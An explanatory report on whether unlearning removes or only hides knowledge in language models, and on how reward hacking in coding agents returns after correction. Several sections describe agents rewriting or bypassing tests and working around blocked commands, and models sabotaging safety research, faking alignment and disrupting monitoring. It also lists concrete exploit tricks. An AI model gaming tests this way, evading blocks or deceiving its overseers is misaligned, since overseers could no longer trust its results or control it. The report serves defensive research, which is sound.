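Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes what happens inside the network. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next. RMU picks a layer and a random direction. For forget-set text, training pushes that layer's activations toward the random direction. For retain-set text, it keeps them close to the original model's. The loss is roughly

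‖h(x_forget) − c · u‖² + α · ‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

where h is the layer's activations, h₀ is the original model's activations on the same text, u is the random direction and c sets how far to push.

On forbidden topics, the later layers receive something close to noise and can't produce a sensible answer. But the formula doesn't depend on those layers, so training with RMU doesn't need to change them. The earlier layers only need to recognize the topic and scramble its representation. If further training stops the scrambling, the rest of what the model needs to answer is still there.

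### The relearning test

To find out whether unlearning had hidden facts or removed them, Deeb and Roger used a test with four steps:

1. Choose facts that are independent, so that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the others. One of their sets consists of events from the 20th century and the years in which they happened.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Train the model briefly on the correct answers to four-fifths of them.
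4. Ask about the remaining fifth.

If the model now correctly answers questions about the facts left out of the brief training, those facts must still have been in its weights. In older tests, researchers often retrained a model on the same facts they tested it on, so a good score could mean that the model had learned them again.

Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. They tried unlearning with gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. Each set of facts had 628 for retraining and 157 for the final questions. The facts appeared as plain text during unlearning and as multiple-choice questions during testing, since real forgetting should not depend on the format.

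Deeb and Roger measured recovery by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy on the last group, after retraining, by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, recovery was at least 88% with every method. That figure covers versions that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on the retain set. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining brought back most of the forgotten years.

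They also checked the test on facts they knew were still in the weights. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays quickly raised it to 83%.

The test can still miss hidden facts. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts would not recover the rest. So high recovery is good evidence that the facts remained, but low recovery is weaker evidence that they are gone.

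### Correcting the recovery figure

A model that guesses on four-choice questions gets 25% of them right, so even perfect removal would not bring the simple ratio down to zero. Retraining can also teach a model something about the format or about which answers are common. A better measure is

corrected recovery = (U − N) / (O − N)

where U is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining, O is the original model's, and N is that of a model that never knew the facts. Deeb and Roger measured N for their invented birthdays. After retraining on some of them, a model that had never seen any got at most 31.2% of the others right. The table uses this value with made-up figures for U and O.

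| Original model (O) | Unlearned model (U) | Simple ratio | Corrected for chance (25%) | Corrected for a model that never knew (31.2%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 80% | 89% | 85% | 83% |
| 90% | 31.5% | 35% | 10% | 0.5% |

The correction barely affects the first row but changes the meaning of the second. This matters for Deeb and Roger's own main experiment with invented birthdays, which the model had learned in a short round of fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of material). Recovery was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. With N at 31.2%, the corrected figure is below 6% however accurate the original model was. These two methods therefore seem to have removed nearly everything the test could detect, although the uncorrected figure suggests that up to a third of the knowledge survived. RMU removed much less, and its recovery remained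 high.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They tested this on only one set of facts, but the result is encouraging for anyone trying to remove something a model learned late in training.

The correction reduces the 88% recovery for pretrained facts much less. If the original model had scored 60% and N were at chance, for example, the corrected recovery would still be 79%.

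### Relearning from related text and from retained data

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024; not the team behind the coding-agent experiments) retrained models on text that was only loosely related to the forgotten material. After one model had unlearned the Harry Potter books, it answered "Emily" when asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. They then trained it on excerpts that never mentioned Hermione Granger, and it gave her name again. In another test, training on general descriptions of the main characters led a model to reproduce passages from one of the novels word for word.

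This kind of training recovered the missing names and titles more than 70% of the time when the unlearning was shallow, but it worked less well after deeper unlearning. More relearning did not always help. In one experiment, with books by invented authors, the success rate fell after about 40 steps.

These results are open to some doubt, because related text might help a model guess an answer. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues avoided this problem in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025, revised January 2026) by studying small image classifiers. These take little compute to retrain from scratch, so the researchers could compare unlearning with the ideal result, a classifier trained without the forget set. In one experiment, the forget set was 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. A classifier that had never seen the pictures recognized about half of them, and classifiers trained on them also recognized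 about half after unlearning.

Siddiqui and colleagues then trained the models further on the retain set alone, which has none of the forgotten pictures. For several unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose from about 50% to nearly 100%, while the classifier retrained from scratch stayed at about 50%. On the corrected measure, with N at 50%, the rise is almost complete recovery.

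The effect was weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retained pictures with ones the original model had never trained on. They could not measure it for typical airplanes, because a classifier recognizes those whether or not it has trained on them. Small image classifiers that have memorized odd pictures are also very different from AI agents. But the experiment rules out the explanation that further training just taught the forgotten material again.

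Developers usually keep training a model after fixing it, and ordinary training on permitted data could unintentionally undo the fix.

### Why harmless text can bring answers back

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that the form of the sentences in the relearning text matters more than their topic. They reexamined an earlier benchmark that had credited the topic and found that its larger sets of relearning text had given the models more training. When they trained the models for the same number of steps on every set, the advantage of related text mostly disappeared. In one case, "Lorem ipsum" filler text worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

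Another experiment used questions about invented authors to separate the effect of topic from that of wording. A model had to forget ten of these authors, including their full names. One relearning set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. Another asked for the full names of different authors, in the same wording as the forgotten questions. The set with the same wording consistently brought back more of the forgotten names. For example, after 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, it restored names within a few updates, while the questions about the same authors restored none.

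This happens because gradient ascent raises the loss more on the wording that many answers share than on the fact to be forgotten. In an answer such as "The full name of the author is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti," most of the words are a shared template. Training the model to answer questions in the same form about other people restores the template, and the name comes back with it. The template corresponds roughly to the shared gate in the toy model.

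Yoon and colleagues also tested a remedy based on this explanation. Before unlearning, they paraphrased the forget set into many forms so that no single template could absorb most of the change. After 50 steps of unlearning with the paraphrased questions, the names did not return during the relearning they tried. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, with an average score on retained authors of 0.31, compared with 0.16 after unlearning with the original questions.

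### How much of the recovery is real?

Most of these studies count correct answers, which can overstate a model's knowledge. A 2026 replication tested six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The original model got 73.2% of the biology questions right, and the RMU version got 28.1%. After fine-tuning on school math problems, the RMU version got 69.5%, recovering 92% of the lost accuracy.

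The replication also included an attempt to undo RMU without further training, by removing the direction in which unlearning had shifted the model's activations. This recovered 57% of the lost accuracy. But when the model had to explain its answers, only 40% of the newly correct answers came with reasoning that supported them (47% for a variant of RMU). The other explanations contradicted the chosen answer, did not support it or made no sense. A smaller check after the math training showed a similar pattern.

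This is a good reason to discount recovery figures based on multiple-choice scores. Still, only 60% to 63% of the models' explanations were sound even for questions they had answered correctly all along. Much of the incoherence was therefore damage from unlearning and not a sign that the recovered answers were lucky guesses. The samples were small, and 40% is still far too much for a method meant to remove the knowledge.

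General damage to a model can make unlearning look either weaker or stronger than it is. In the same replication, a version unlearned by gradient difference improved from 26.4% to 54.1% on the biology questions after the math training, but it also improved from 24.9% to 54.7% on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects. Unlearning had broken the whole model and the training repaired it, so the biology result is weak evidence of hidden knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes the opposite mistake, in which a model appears to resist relearning because unlearning has made it collapse. The RMU version in that study had not collapsed, and a modest amount of retraining raised its accuracy on forgotten topics by 27 percentage points.

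### Moving the weights farther

Siddiqui and colleagues found that how far unlearning had moved a model's weights predicted whether the model would relearn. The methods that failed worst had changed the weights least. The researchers also blended the original and unlearned weights in different proportions. With a vulnerable method, every blend stayed accurate. When they blended the original with a model retrained from scratch, accuracy collapsed partway between the two, which suggests that the models had reached quite different solutions.

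Weight-space regularization tries to make a model resist relearning by pushing its weights away from their original values. One version adds random noise to every weight, then repairs the model by training it on the retain set. Another includes the distance from the original weights in the training objective. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods but reduced the model's accuracy. The methods that resisted best did worst on new pictures.

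*Spectral Unlearning* (November 2026) reports progress with language models. Its method updates each weight matrix as a whole instead of adjusting each weight separately. For every unlearning objective tested, this made the forgotten text harder to extract after the model relearned on a tenth of the forget set. The best version stayed close to a model trained only on the retain set. But this was a fairly light test, and a longer attack might recover more.

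### Distilling into a fresh model

Lee and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that good outputs don't prove removal. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. The English-only model was the ideal because it had never learned Korean, which they wanted to remove from the bilingual model. They trained the bilingual model to copy the ideal model's outputs in both languages until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. When they then trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. The same thing happened with multiplication and division.

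By contrast, a model that started from random weights and copied the same outputs relearned Korean about as slowly as the ideal model did. Those outputs contained little of the unwanted skill, and the model had no old weights from which to recover the rest.

In practice, this suggests suppressing a skill with ordinary unlearning and then distilling the model, which means training a fresh one to copy it. Using a fresh model also makes subliminal learning less likely, though it may not prevent it entirely.

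Distillation costs far more than ordinary unlearning. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed a version called UNDO, which damages the old weights instead of discarding them. The student starts from

(1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

where θ_suppressed is the weights after ordinary unlearning, N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise and α sets how much of the old model to replace. A higher α gives more resistance to relearning but makes the repair longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

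UNDO's results were weaker on Google's Gemma-2-2B, a larger model that Lee and colleagues had not trained themselves. UNDO made it more resistant to relearning on the WMDP questions, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they distilled the model too little, using only 0.015% as much text as it was originally trained on.

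### Filtering the data before training

Developers can also keep unwanted material out of the training data from the start. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) recommends this, arguing that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on data from which they had filtered text related to biological threats. A list of keywords flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a small classifier then checked some of them. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing that training required, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of relevant text, more than ten times what the best methods applied after training could withstand.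 Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those methods but did not bring the knowledge back in the filtered models.

This protects strongly against accidental relearning but less well against a determined attacker, since the whole retraining run took about 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, so an agent with a search tool might find at run time what its developers had kept out of its weights.

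In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi combined filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, then used part of it for one gradient ascent step after every 50 ordinary training steps. They measured how much retraining on medical papers each model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | Retraining needed, smallest model (113 million weights) | Retraining needed, largest model (1.03 billion weights) |
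| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering whole documents | 0.13 million tokens | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.17 million tokens | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.16 million tokens | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering plus gradient ascent during pretraining | 0.39 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens |

The combined method required about 20 times as much retraining as filtering alone in the largest model, and its advantage grew with model size. But that was still only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.010% of what the model had read in pretraining, and every method eventually failed. These amounts are much smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in part because the measures differ. A model may learn to predict the style of medical papers well before it knows enough to pass an exam. Glarou and Jaggi found that at the end of the attack, the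 model still did worse on medical questions with the combined method than with filtering alone.

A developer can't apply either kind of filtering to an existing model. After an incident reveals an unwanted behavior, using filtering means paying to pretrain a new model.

### Knowledge and tendencies to act

Most of these experiments test whether a model can state a fact. After an incident, responders want to know what an agent will tend to do, and not all of the findings about facts apply to behavior.

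A model that has truly lost Hermione Granger's name can't work it out by reasoning, but an agent that has lost a learned habit of leaving notes could still come up with the idea on its own, as an agent did in May 2026 with no earlier board to copy. Removing the knowledge behind the idea isn't practical, because the agent's ordinary work requires it to know that other programs can read a file on a shared server.

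Filtering also seems to work worse on tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge because such knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as toxicity can emerge without any particular fact. If they are right, deleting every description of a message board from the training data would probably do little to stop agents from starting one.

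The relearning test is also harder to apply to tendencies. It needs independent cases, so that training on some teaches nothing about the others. Deeb and Roger note that this rules out abilities such as coding. Tendencies have the same problem. If a developer retrains a repaired agent on a few examples of misconduct and it then misbehaves elsewhere, the old disposition may have returned, or the examples may have taught a new one. A model that never had the disposition might respond the same way. N would then be close to O in the formula for corrected recovery, and the result would be close to meaningless.

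The experiments by Lee and colleagues are closer to an incident with an AI agent because they concern skills, such as reading Korean and doing multiplication, rather than separate facts. Their bilingual model behaved almost like one that had never learned Korean, yet it was much easier to teach Korean again. A repaired agent could likewise behave well in every test and still pick up its old habit unusually quickly in later training. Yoon and colleagues also found that when they used safety training, which teaches a model to refuse, to suppress the answers it was meant to forget, the effect was far easier to undo than unlearning.

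Two simple methods removed nearly all of the invented birthdays that a model had learned in a short round of fine-tuning. This gives some reason for optimism about removing behavior learned through reinforcement learning, which also usually comes after pretraining. But OpenAI's models were rewarded for probing their surroundings over long training runs, so their habits may be more deeply ingrained than the birthdays were.

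## How reward hacking returns after it is corrected

Reward hacking resembles the behavior in an agent incident more closely than a forgotten fact does, because it is a tendency to act and reinforcement learning produces it. OpenAI's training runs had also been reinforcing it before July. Researchers have corrected reward hacking in several ways, and some then checked whether it came back.

### A coding agent that edits its tests

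Suppose a developer trains an agent to fix bugs, with a reward of 1 if the tests pass afterward and 0 if they fail. The agent makes 16 attempts at a hard bug. It fixes the bug in one attempt, rewrites the tests so that they always pass in another, and fails in the other 14. The average score is 2/16, or 0.125, so R − b in the update formula given earlier is 0.875 for both the real fix and the rewritten tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) notes that training reinforces the hack "just as it would reinforce a real solution". The hack may even gain more in the long run, because it works on every bug while each real fix works on only one.

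The developer notices and considers four corrections.

Deleting the altered tests and restoring the originals does nothing to the policy. The next attempt starts with clean tests and the same chance of rewriting them. (Deletion can help when the agent remembers its earlier attempts. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory that carried over and a hidden solution they could look up. Models often took several games to discover the trick, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again. Clearing the memory might well have interrupted that.)

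Repairing the environment, such as by making the tests read-only, changes the policy only if training continues. Otherwise, it only masks the behavior. When training continues, each attempt to edit the tests scores below average and becomes less likely. But training can only discourage what the agent tries, so the correction weakens as attempts become rare. In the simplest case, with two choices, the average update against editing is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of editing. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1%, or about 25 times weaker. These updates also come only from this one environment.

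Penalizing detected hacks can work while the loophole stays open, but the penalty has to outweigh the reward from hacks the detector misses. In a benchmark of training fixes on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, an answer received 0.5 points for correct formatting and 3 more for passing the tests, and a detected hack lost 3. With a detector that caught 90% of hacks, the average hack scored 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, while an honest failure scored 0.5. Hacking became the dominant behavior in one run. The penalty would have had to exceed 3.33 for the average hack to score less than an honest failure.

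If the agent learned the hack by imitating demonstrations, the last option is to remove those demonstrations. Deleting them from the dataset doesn't change the trained weights, so the developer has to return to a checkpoint from before the agent saw them and train again without them. The new policy won't learn the hack from that source, though it may still discover it through reinforcement learning.

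### When the loophole reopens

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tested what remains in a model after its reward is repaired. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open coding model, on programming problems. It could fool the tests by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, exiting before the tests finished, or adding a settings file that changed the results. By about step 164 of training, at least a quarter of its solutions were hacks.

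At about step 180, when the hacking rate was 40%, Beigi and colleagues made copies of the model and continued training them with different rewards. One copy earned reward only for solving the problem. Its hacking rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. These rates include any solution that would have fooled the old tests, so the model was writing fewer hacks. After 80 steps, the researchers brought back the flawed tests. The hacking rate rose above 25% again in 22 steps, 7.5 times as fast as the first time.

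This is relearning, much as in the unlearning experiments. The comparison with step 164 may exaggerate the effect somewhat, because the original model had also had less training on the problems. A better control would be a model trained for just as long on the true reward before its first exposure to the flawed tests.

Beigi and colleagues also showed the model a fixed set of hacks and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and why. At the start of the split, the model answered all three questions well for about 74% of the hacks, and this share hardly changed under the true reward. A good code reviewer would also do well on these questions, so the score measures knowledge of the exploits rather than an inclination to use them. The fast return of hacking is better evidence of that inclination.

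Three other copies got a partial repair that closed two of the loopholes. Sixty steps later, they were hacking in 49% to 61% of their solutions, depending on which loophole was still open. The rate had leveled off at about 65% with all three open, so the partial repair mostly shifted the hacking to the remaining loophole.

Reward hacking has also returned after correction outside controlled experiments. Rogero's survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), reports that when the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, agents tried to get around the block with other commands. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes an experiment in which models looked for loopholes in simulated rules, including some based on drug patents, and researchers added a patch whenever a model exploited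 one. New loopholes were still accumulating after 100 rounds. Many patches targeted the visible terms that earned the reward, so a model could comply with the patch and keep using the same underlying trick.

A more thorough repair removes every route the developers can think of. During work on *Maco-RL* (2026), a method for training agents, models recovered fixes from a project's version history and copied working code from leftover build folders. The developers removed the history, the build files, installed copies of the projects and parallel source folders. They also isolated the test files and restored them before scoring. These measures were sensible, but they addressed only the leaks the developers knew about.

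### Hacking that returns within one training run

Hacking can also fade and return when nobody has corrected anything. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems. They gave the models permission to rewrite the function that tested their code, but never suggested doing so. Training went through three phases:

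1. For about ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but badly. Their new tests still checked the answer, and their own code failed them.
2. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly. They seldom succeeded.
3. After about step 25, they returned to rewriting the tests and replaced the checks with statements that only printed something. These hacks worked, and they soon dominated training.

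Both models showed this pattern with all five random seeds (random starting conditions for the experiment). By the end, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of test problems and Llama-3.2-3B hacked 78.9%.

The rewards explain most of this. Code received a reward of 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing every test. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability s receives about 0.5 + 3s on average, and a hack that works with probability q receives about 0.5 + 3q, so hacking becomes more common when q is greater than s. At first q was close to zero, but once the models found a hack that always worked, each use of it received 3.5. Without access to the tests, Phi-4-mini learned to solve only about 15% of held-out problems, which would give an average reward of about 0.95 per attempt.

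Wu and Tang tested this explanation by changing how strongly training rewarded honest solutions. Phi-4-mini kept solving easier problems honestly and never went back to hacking, but the weaker Llama model did go back. They then limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. Hacking returned sooner in both models when the limit was lower.

The rebound is therefore not an example of a behavior surviving a cleanup. It shows responders that a low rate of hacking can reflect what is being rewarded at the moment. Someone who inspected these models at step 20 would have seen hacking in decline and might have attributed this to their own latest change. The rebound also supports OpenAI's plan to reward agents for recognizing a broken task and stopping, since this gives them an honest way to earn some reward when they can't succeed.

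Yudelson and Ivanov came closer to testing a correction in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained large open models in coding environments with many loopholes, and partway through they added a prompt that forbade reward hacking in the strongest terms. Hacking dropped but soon rose again, and in the transcripts they read, the models never mentioned the prompt. The hacks still earned reward, so the models learned to ignore the ban.

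### Comparing the remedies

The most useful experiments measure hacking while the loophole is still open, because tests run after it is closed give little evidence of what the policy would do with an open one.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simple task in which a model must reach a target number by combining given numbers with arithmetic. The model returns one file with its answer and another with the test, and it can cheat by changing either. Before reinforcement learning, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned eight small models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test. Keeping every passing solution is common practice, but o4-mini had cheated in about 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200.

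Six of the eight models did not learn to hack from reinforcement learning alone. Fine-tuning on the o4-mini solutions left their hacking rates near zero, but several then learned to hack within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B reached 96%. A test between the two stages would have found almost nothing wrong. (Not every model was susceptible. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout.)

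Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B. They penalized hacks, told the model not to change the tests, and used inoculation prompting, in which the developer gives the model permission to hack during training and withdraws it afterward. They also removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning.

Wu and Tang tried to make the reward depend on the model's internal activity. They compared this activity when the model read sentences about taking illegitimate shortcuts with its activity on similar sentences about doing things properly. None of the sentences were about programming. They used the average difference as a "shortcut" direction and, during training, reduced the reward for attempts with unusually high activity in this direction.

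The table compares these results with the Qwen3-4B benchmark, the reward switch by Beigi and colleagues, and a test of more secure environments, described below.

| Remedy | Model | Hacking without it | Hacking with it | Loophole open during measurement? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove cheating examples before fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | Near zero | Yes |
| Penalize detected hacks | Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | Below 20% | Yes |
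| Inoculation prompting | Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | Near zero after permission ends | Yes |
| Penalize hacks, perfect detector | Qwen3-4B | 79% | About 0% | Yes |
| Penalize hacks, 90% accurate detector | Qwen3-4B | 79% | 15% | Yes |
| Leave detected hacks out of training, perfect detector | Qwen3-4B | 79% | 0.9% | Yes |
| Penalize hacks flagged by an AI judge | Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 31.6% | Yes |
| Reduce rewards for shortcut-like activity | Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 24.9% | Yes |
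| Switch to the true reward | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 40% | 3% | Yes, but hacks earned nothing |
| Secure the environment | Average of 13 models | 6.5% | 0.8% | Mostly closed |

The rows come from different tasks, so small differences between them mean little. Within *Countdown-Code*, filtering clearly worked best. Hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model eventually solved about 78% of the problems, more than with any other remedy. Penalties also let honest performance recover. The prompts against cheating worked poorly. The stricter one reduced hacking but also reduced honest solutions to zero.

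Filtering has limits as a response to an incident. It worked for Khalifa and colleagues because they could check every answer exactly and did so before training. Two of the eight models also found the hack without any cheating examples, so filtering alone would not have protected them. As far as OpenAI's report explains, its agents had picked up much of their habit from reinforcement learning, where there was no set of bad examples to remove beforehand.

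In the Qwen3-4B benchmark, penalizing hacks worked better than leaving them out of training. Leaving out an attempt removes its reward but doesn't discourage it. Even with a perfect detector, some models that were never rewarded for hacks kept rewriting the tests alongside correct answers, and a little real hacking returned. The results also varied a lot between runs. The 15% figure for the less accurate detector is an average of three runs, and the model had learned to hack in only one of them. Penalizing visible signs of hacking can also leave the behavior in place but make it harder to see.

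#### Securing the environment

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how much reward hacking can be reduced by improving the environment without changing the model. The benchmark gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek realistic tasks with shortcuts, such as a folder of precomputed answers next to a large log file. Thaman then restricted which files the models could read, protected the scoring files, varied the intermediate results and verified each step. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after).

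This is a large benefit for little cost, but it is masking.

Thaman also made the honest work harder while keeping the shortcuts the same, and all 13 models hacked more. The rate for OpenAI's o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had not hacked at all on the standard tasks, reached 1.8% and 1.2%. Neither increase is statistically significant on its own, but the pattern across models is. That pattern fits Wu and Tang's explanation, although these models were not learning during the test. A developer who tests a repaired model only on tasks it can do easily may miss the conditions under which it hacks.

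### How inoculation prompting works

In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that the loophole exists and that using it is acceptable, then removes this text before anyone uses the model. Training is meant to teach the model to associate the hack with the permission. In the notation used earlier, updates raise π(hack | task and permission), and the developer hopes that π(hack | task) rises much less. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes this as moving the trigger for the harmful behavior outside the situations the model normally meets.

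There may also be a simpler effect. If the permission makes the model hack successfully on all 16 attempts at a problem, every attempt earns the same score, so R − b is zero and training has nothing to reinforce. Without the permission, a rare successful hack would score higher than the failed attempts and get a large update.

In *Countdown-Code*, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B hacked almost every time when they had permission to hack, and almost never after Khalifa and colleagues removed it. The same approach gave only modest protection in the Qwen3-4B benchmark. Without the permission, some runs rarely hacked, but others had learned the habit almost completely. The wording of the permission that protected best also hurt coding performance most.

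Permission to reward hack seems to protect a model only if it is part of the training prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) instead trained a model in advance on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. This did not protect the model from the wider misconduct that can follow from learning to hack.

Even when inoculation works, the weights still contain a policy that hacks when the context indicates that hacking is allowed. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide misconduct behind such triggers, and Rogero cites it as evidence of gaps in inoculation. When agents read each other's messages, the trigger could come from another agent instead of the developer. For example, a message board note saying that the tests are broken and everyone may bypass them could resemble the training prompt closely enough to set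 off the behavior. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

### Good conduct in chat and misconduct in agentic work

Most of the remedies above try to stop the hacking, but a model that learns to hack may also learn other kinds of misconduct. Broad misconduct that appears after training on a narrow fault is called emergent misalignment. The best-known study of how reward hacking can cause it is Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025).

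MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model about some reward hacks, through invented documents or its prompt, and trained it in coding environments that Anthropic used for its own models. The model learned to hack, and then also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share its developers' aims. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard kind of safety training based on people's ratings, the model behaved well in casual chats, but according to Rogero, it still misbehaved on more complex tasks.

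This safety training changed the model's weights but left much of the problem in place. Training changes a model's behavior most on the kinds of input it covers, and this training resembled chat. The corrected model would therefore have behaved well in an interview, but might have returned to its old behavior when given a coding agent's tools.

Yudelson and Ivanov list the three mitigations that worked in Anthropic's study:

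- preventing the reward hacking in the first place
- making the safety training more diverse
- inoculation prompting

The second fits the coverage explanation. The third, permission to hack, had a different purpose here than in *Countdown-Code*. Anthropic's model could go on hacking during training, and the permission was meant to stop the hacking from spreading into sabotage and deceit.

#### Less consistent results with open models

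Outside researchers have had trouble reproducing the misconduct. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) describes an attempt by the UK AI Security Institute with four open models of 7 to 120 billion weights. Models learned to hack in most training runs, but broader misconduct appeared only in some models and tests. Much of it came from one test of whether a model will frame a colleague. One version of the 7-billion-weight Olmo model did so in 65% of cases but disrupted its monitoring in only 4%.

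Golechha and colleagues also found that training on the invented documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned, before any reinforcement learning. In those models, at least some of the misconduct came from training on documents about hacking rather than from hacking itself. Their results on inoculation were also unclear. On two of the tests, models that had received inoculation prompts showed the most misconduct, the opposite of what Anthropic's result would predict.

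Yudelson and Ivanov used no such documents. Their models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, discovered the hacks during training and later cheated in coding environments they had never seen. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. Yudelson and Ivanov found essentially no broader misconduct, even with the tests from Anthropic's study. In unfamiliar settings, the models also gave up easily and often tried only the first exploit they thought of. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models had learned a collection of useful tricks and a mild preference for using them, rather than a general drive to get reward.

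Reward hacking therefore spreads to similar tasks quite reliably, but whether it spreads into sabotage or deceit depends on factors nobody has identified. Anthropic's model was trained differently from the open ones and may be more capable. Golechha and colleagues suggest that it may also have associated hacking more strongly with bad character. The safer course for responders is to test a model that has learned to hack for other misconduct, without treating the hacking alone as proof of it.

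### Recurrence in newer models

Rogero's survey collects cases of reward hacking from successive models. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one coding benchmark. The coding company Cursor audited Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successes on another benchmark and judged that 63% came from retrieving a known solution. METR later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any other public model it had evaluated on them.

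These figures show that reward hacking keeps appearing, but they come from different tests, so they don't establish a trend. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 never hacked on Thaman's standard tasks. Opus 4.6 may have been more prone to hacking, or METR's tasks may have been harder and had more tempting loopholes. Rogero calls the evidence mixed on whether more capable models hack more often.

The survey is also inexact in places. It says OpenAI was unaware of its agents' activity until the server crashed in early July, but some of the company's staff had noticed the message board in May and June. Thaman's paper supports Rogero's statement that models that don't hack on standard tasks may start to on harder ones, but only as a pattern across all the models.

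A new model may learn a reward hack afresh because the developer trains it in environments with the same kinds of loophole, or it may learn the hack from the old model's outputs. Rogero retells a harmless example of the second from OpenAI, which wanted to give its models a "nerdy" personality. The reward it used for this gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the trained models mentioned them more. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on those answers, and the habit spread through several versions of ChatGPT. Fixing the reward would have dealt with the original cause but not with the answers already in the training data.

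### Which corrections carry over to new situations

Among the remedies, penalties have the most direct evidence of carrying over to other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, where the models cheated by copying expected answers from the visible tests into their code. This was a different trick from the one they had learned during arithmetic training. When that training included no penalty, 38% of Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions were hacks, compared with 15% under the largest penalty. The rate was about 3% before the training, so the penalty prevented most but not all of the spread. On a harder set of problems, the penalty reduced the rate from 14% to 3%.

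Judging by Anthropic's study, diverse safety training also seems to carry over. Inoculation carries over in some experiments but not in others. Filtering keeps a model from learning a hack from examples, which is better than correcting it afterward, but it can't help once the hack is in the weights.

Closing some loopholes mostly shifts the hacking to the ones that remain. Closing all the known ones can greatly reduce hacking in that environment, but gives no assurance about the next environment. Switching to the true reward is harder to classify. It changed what the 14-billion-parameter model wrote, and the change lasted as long as that reward stayed in place.

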